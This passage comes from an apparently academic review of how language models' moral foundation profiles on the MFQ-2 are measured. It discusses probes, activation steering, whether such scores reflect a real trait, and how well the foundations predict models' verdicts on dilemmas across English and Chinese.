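Here s is how strongly the item activates its foundation inside the model, w is how much that foundation affects the rating, and c is the rating the model gives when no foundation is involved. Probes and activation directions measure s, but a moral profile also depends on w and c.

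Two invented models recognize every foundation equally well, with s = 3 for moral items and s = 0 for the item about being good at math.

| Model | c | w for every foundation | Rating of moral items | Rating of the math item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the foundations evenly | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Ignores them when it answers | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Both models have perfectly flat profiles at 4, and a probe would find the foundations equally distinct in both. Only the attention check distinguishes them. The Norwegian models that failed their attention checks might therefore have had distinct representations of the foundations, even if those representations barely affected their ratings.

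The same reasoning could apply to models whose profile is flat in only one language. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, trained probes across languages and found that moral representations in the middle layers are partly shared. If this is also true of GPT-4o-mini, its flat Arabic profile could arise when it turns the moral content it has recognized into a rating, though nobody has tested this.

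Steering gives some information about w. Yu and colleagues added a foundation's direction to a model's activations while it answered the MFQ-2, and subtracted it in other runs. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose or fell nearly in proportion to the amount added or subtracted. So the directions can influence the ratings as well as reflect what a text is about.

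In the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, the same amount of steering moved the care score almost six times as much as the authority score. Instruction training made all the Qwen models two to four times harder to steer, but made Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B easier to steer.

Andersen and Dichas flattened two Qwen3 profiles by steering with directions that were each built from a single pair of sentences. Yu and colleagues used hundreds of scenarios, chose the most responsive layer for each foundation and kept the changes small, so the two results are compatible. But Yu and colleagues fitted these effects only to the foundation they were steering. If the care direction also raised loyalty and purity, it may have worked partly by raising ratings in general.

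Steering could help explain a flat profile if researchers measured every foundation's score each time they steered the model. If the model weighs the foundations evenly, steering along each foundation's direction should change that foundation's score by a similar amount and affect the others much less. If steering along these directions doesn't change any of the scores, the ratings probably don't depend on the foundations.

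### Whether there is a trait to measure

Psychologists usually treat a foundation score as a measure of a trait, a lasting feature of a person that influences their answers to all six items and their other judgments. Peereboom and colleagues argue in *Cognitive Phantoms* that human questionnaires may not measure any such trait in language models. If so, it would be a mistake to ask whether a flat profile is balanced, because there would be no moral weights for the profile to describe.

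Several results support this doubt. Meyer and colleagues found that models' apparently consistent personality scores depended on all the items being scored in the same direction. Abdurahman and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's foundation scores were related to one another quite differently from people's. The results from Nunes and colleagues support the doubt less than they seem to, because they come from repeated runs of single models.

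Steering experiments by Yu and colleagues provide some contrary evidence. They also steered their models along a direction from authority toward care, then gave them a questionnaire about general human values. In 76% of 84 comparisons, the answers moved the way moral psychology predicts, such as toward concern for others' welfare and away from tradition. Answers to a single question about political ideology moved the expected way in only 4 of the 14 models. The directions therefore have some influence beyond the moral questionnaire, though this test showed it only for other self-ratings. The results also don't establish that an unsteered model has a stable setting for each foundation.

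Another reply is that scores can be useful without measuring a trait, as long as they predict new cases well. An insurer can use a driver's postcode to predict accidents, although a postcode isn't part of anyone's character.

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, use the foundations in this practical way and say that they aren't measuring human traits. They gave 13 models about 1,900 everyday dilemmas from American-leaning and Chinese sources and asked whether the narrator had behaved badly. Five models had rated how strongly each dilemma involved each MFQ-2 foundation, from −2 to 2. The researchers then fitted this equation to each model's verdicts:

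log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × care + β₂ × equality + … + β₆ × purity

Here p is the probability of a harsh verdict, and β₀ is the model's general tendency to be harsh. The other coefficients, which Li and colleagues call the model's moral fingerprint, measure how much each foundation in a dilemma changes the verdict. On dilemmas not used to fit the equation, it gave a harshly judged case a higher p than a leniently judged one about 77% of the time in English and 78% in Chinese. Guessing would give 50%.

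This is good evidence that the foundations help describe models' judgments, but not that questionnaire profiles do, because the predictions come from the content of the dilemmas, not from the models' ratings of their own values. A combined study could check whether models with higher loyalty scores on the MFQ-2 also have larger loyalty coefficients. If a flat profile really is balanced, the model's coefficients should also be more even across foundations than those of models with steep profiles.

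Such a study would need to split some foundations further. Li and colleagues predicted verdicts better after dividing authority into family and institutional authority, which a questionnaire combines into one score. A model's answers could favour deference to parents and distrust of officials, and an average authority score would hide both patterns.

A test of whether a profile predicts other judgments would also have to cover more than one language. Li and colleagues tested nine models, varying the language of the dilemma separately from the language the model reasoned in. Changing the language of the dilemma shifted the share of harsh verdicts by an average of 3.5 percentage points, and changing the language of reasoning shifted it by 7.2. A profile from an English questionnaire may therefore predict a model's verdicts poorly when the model reasons in Chinese, even if it predicts its English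 verdicts well.
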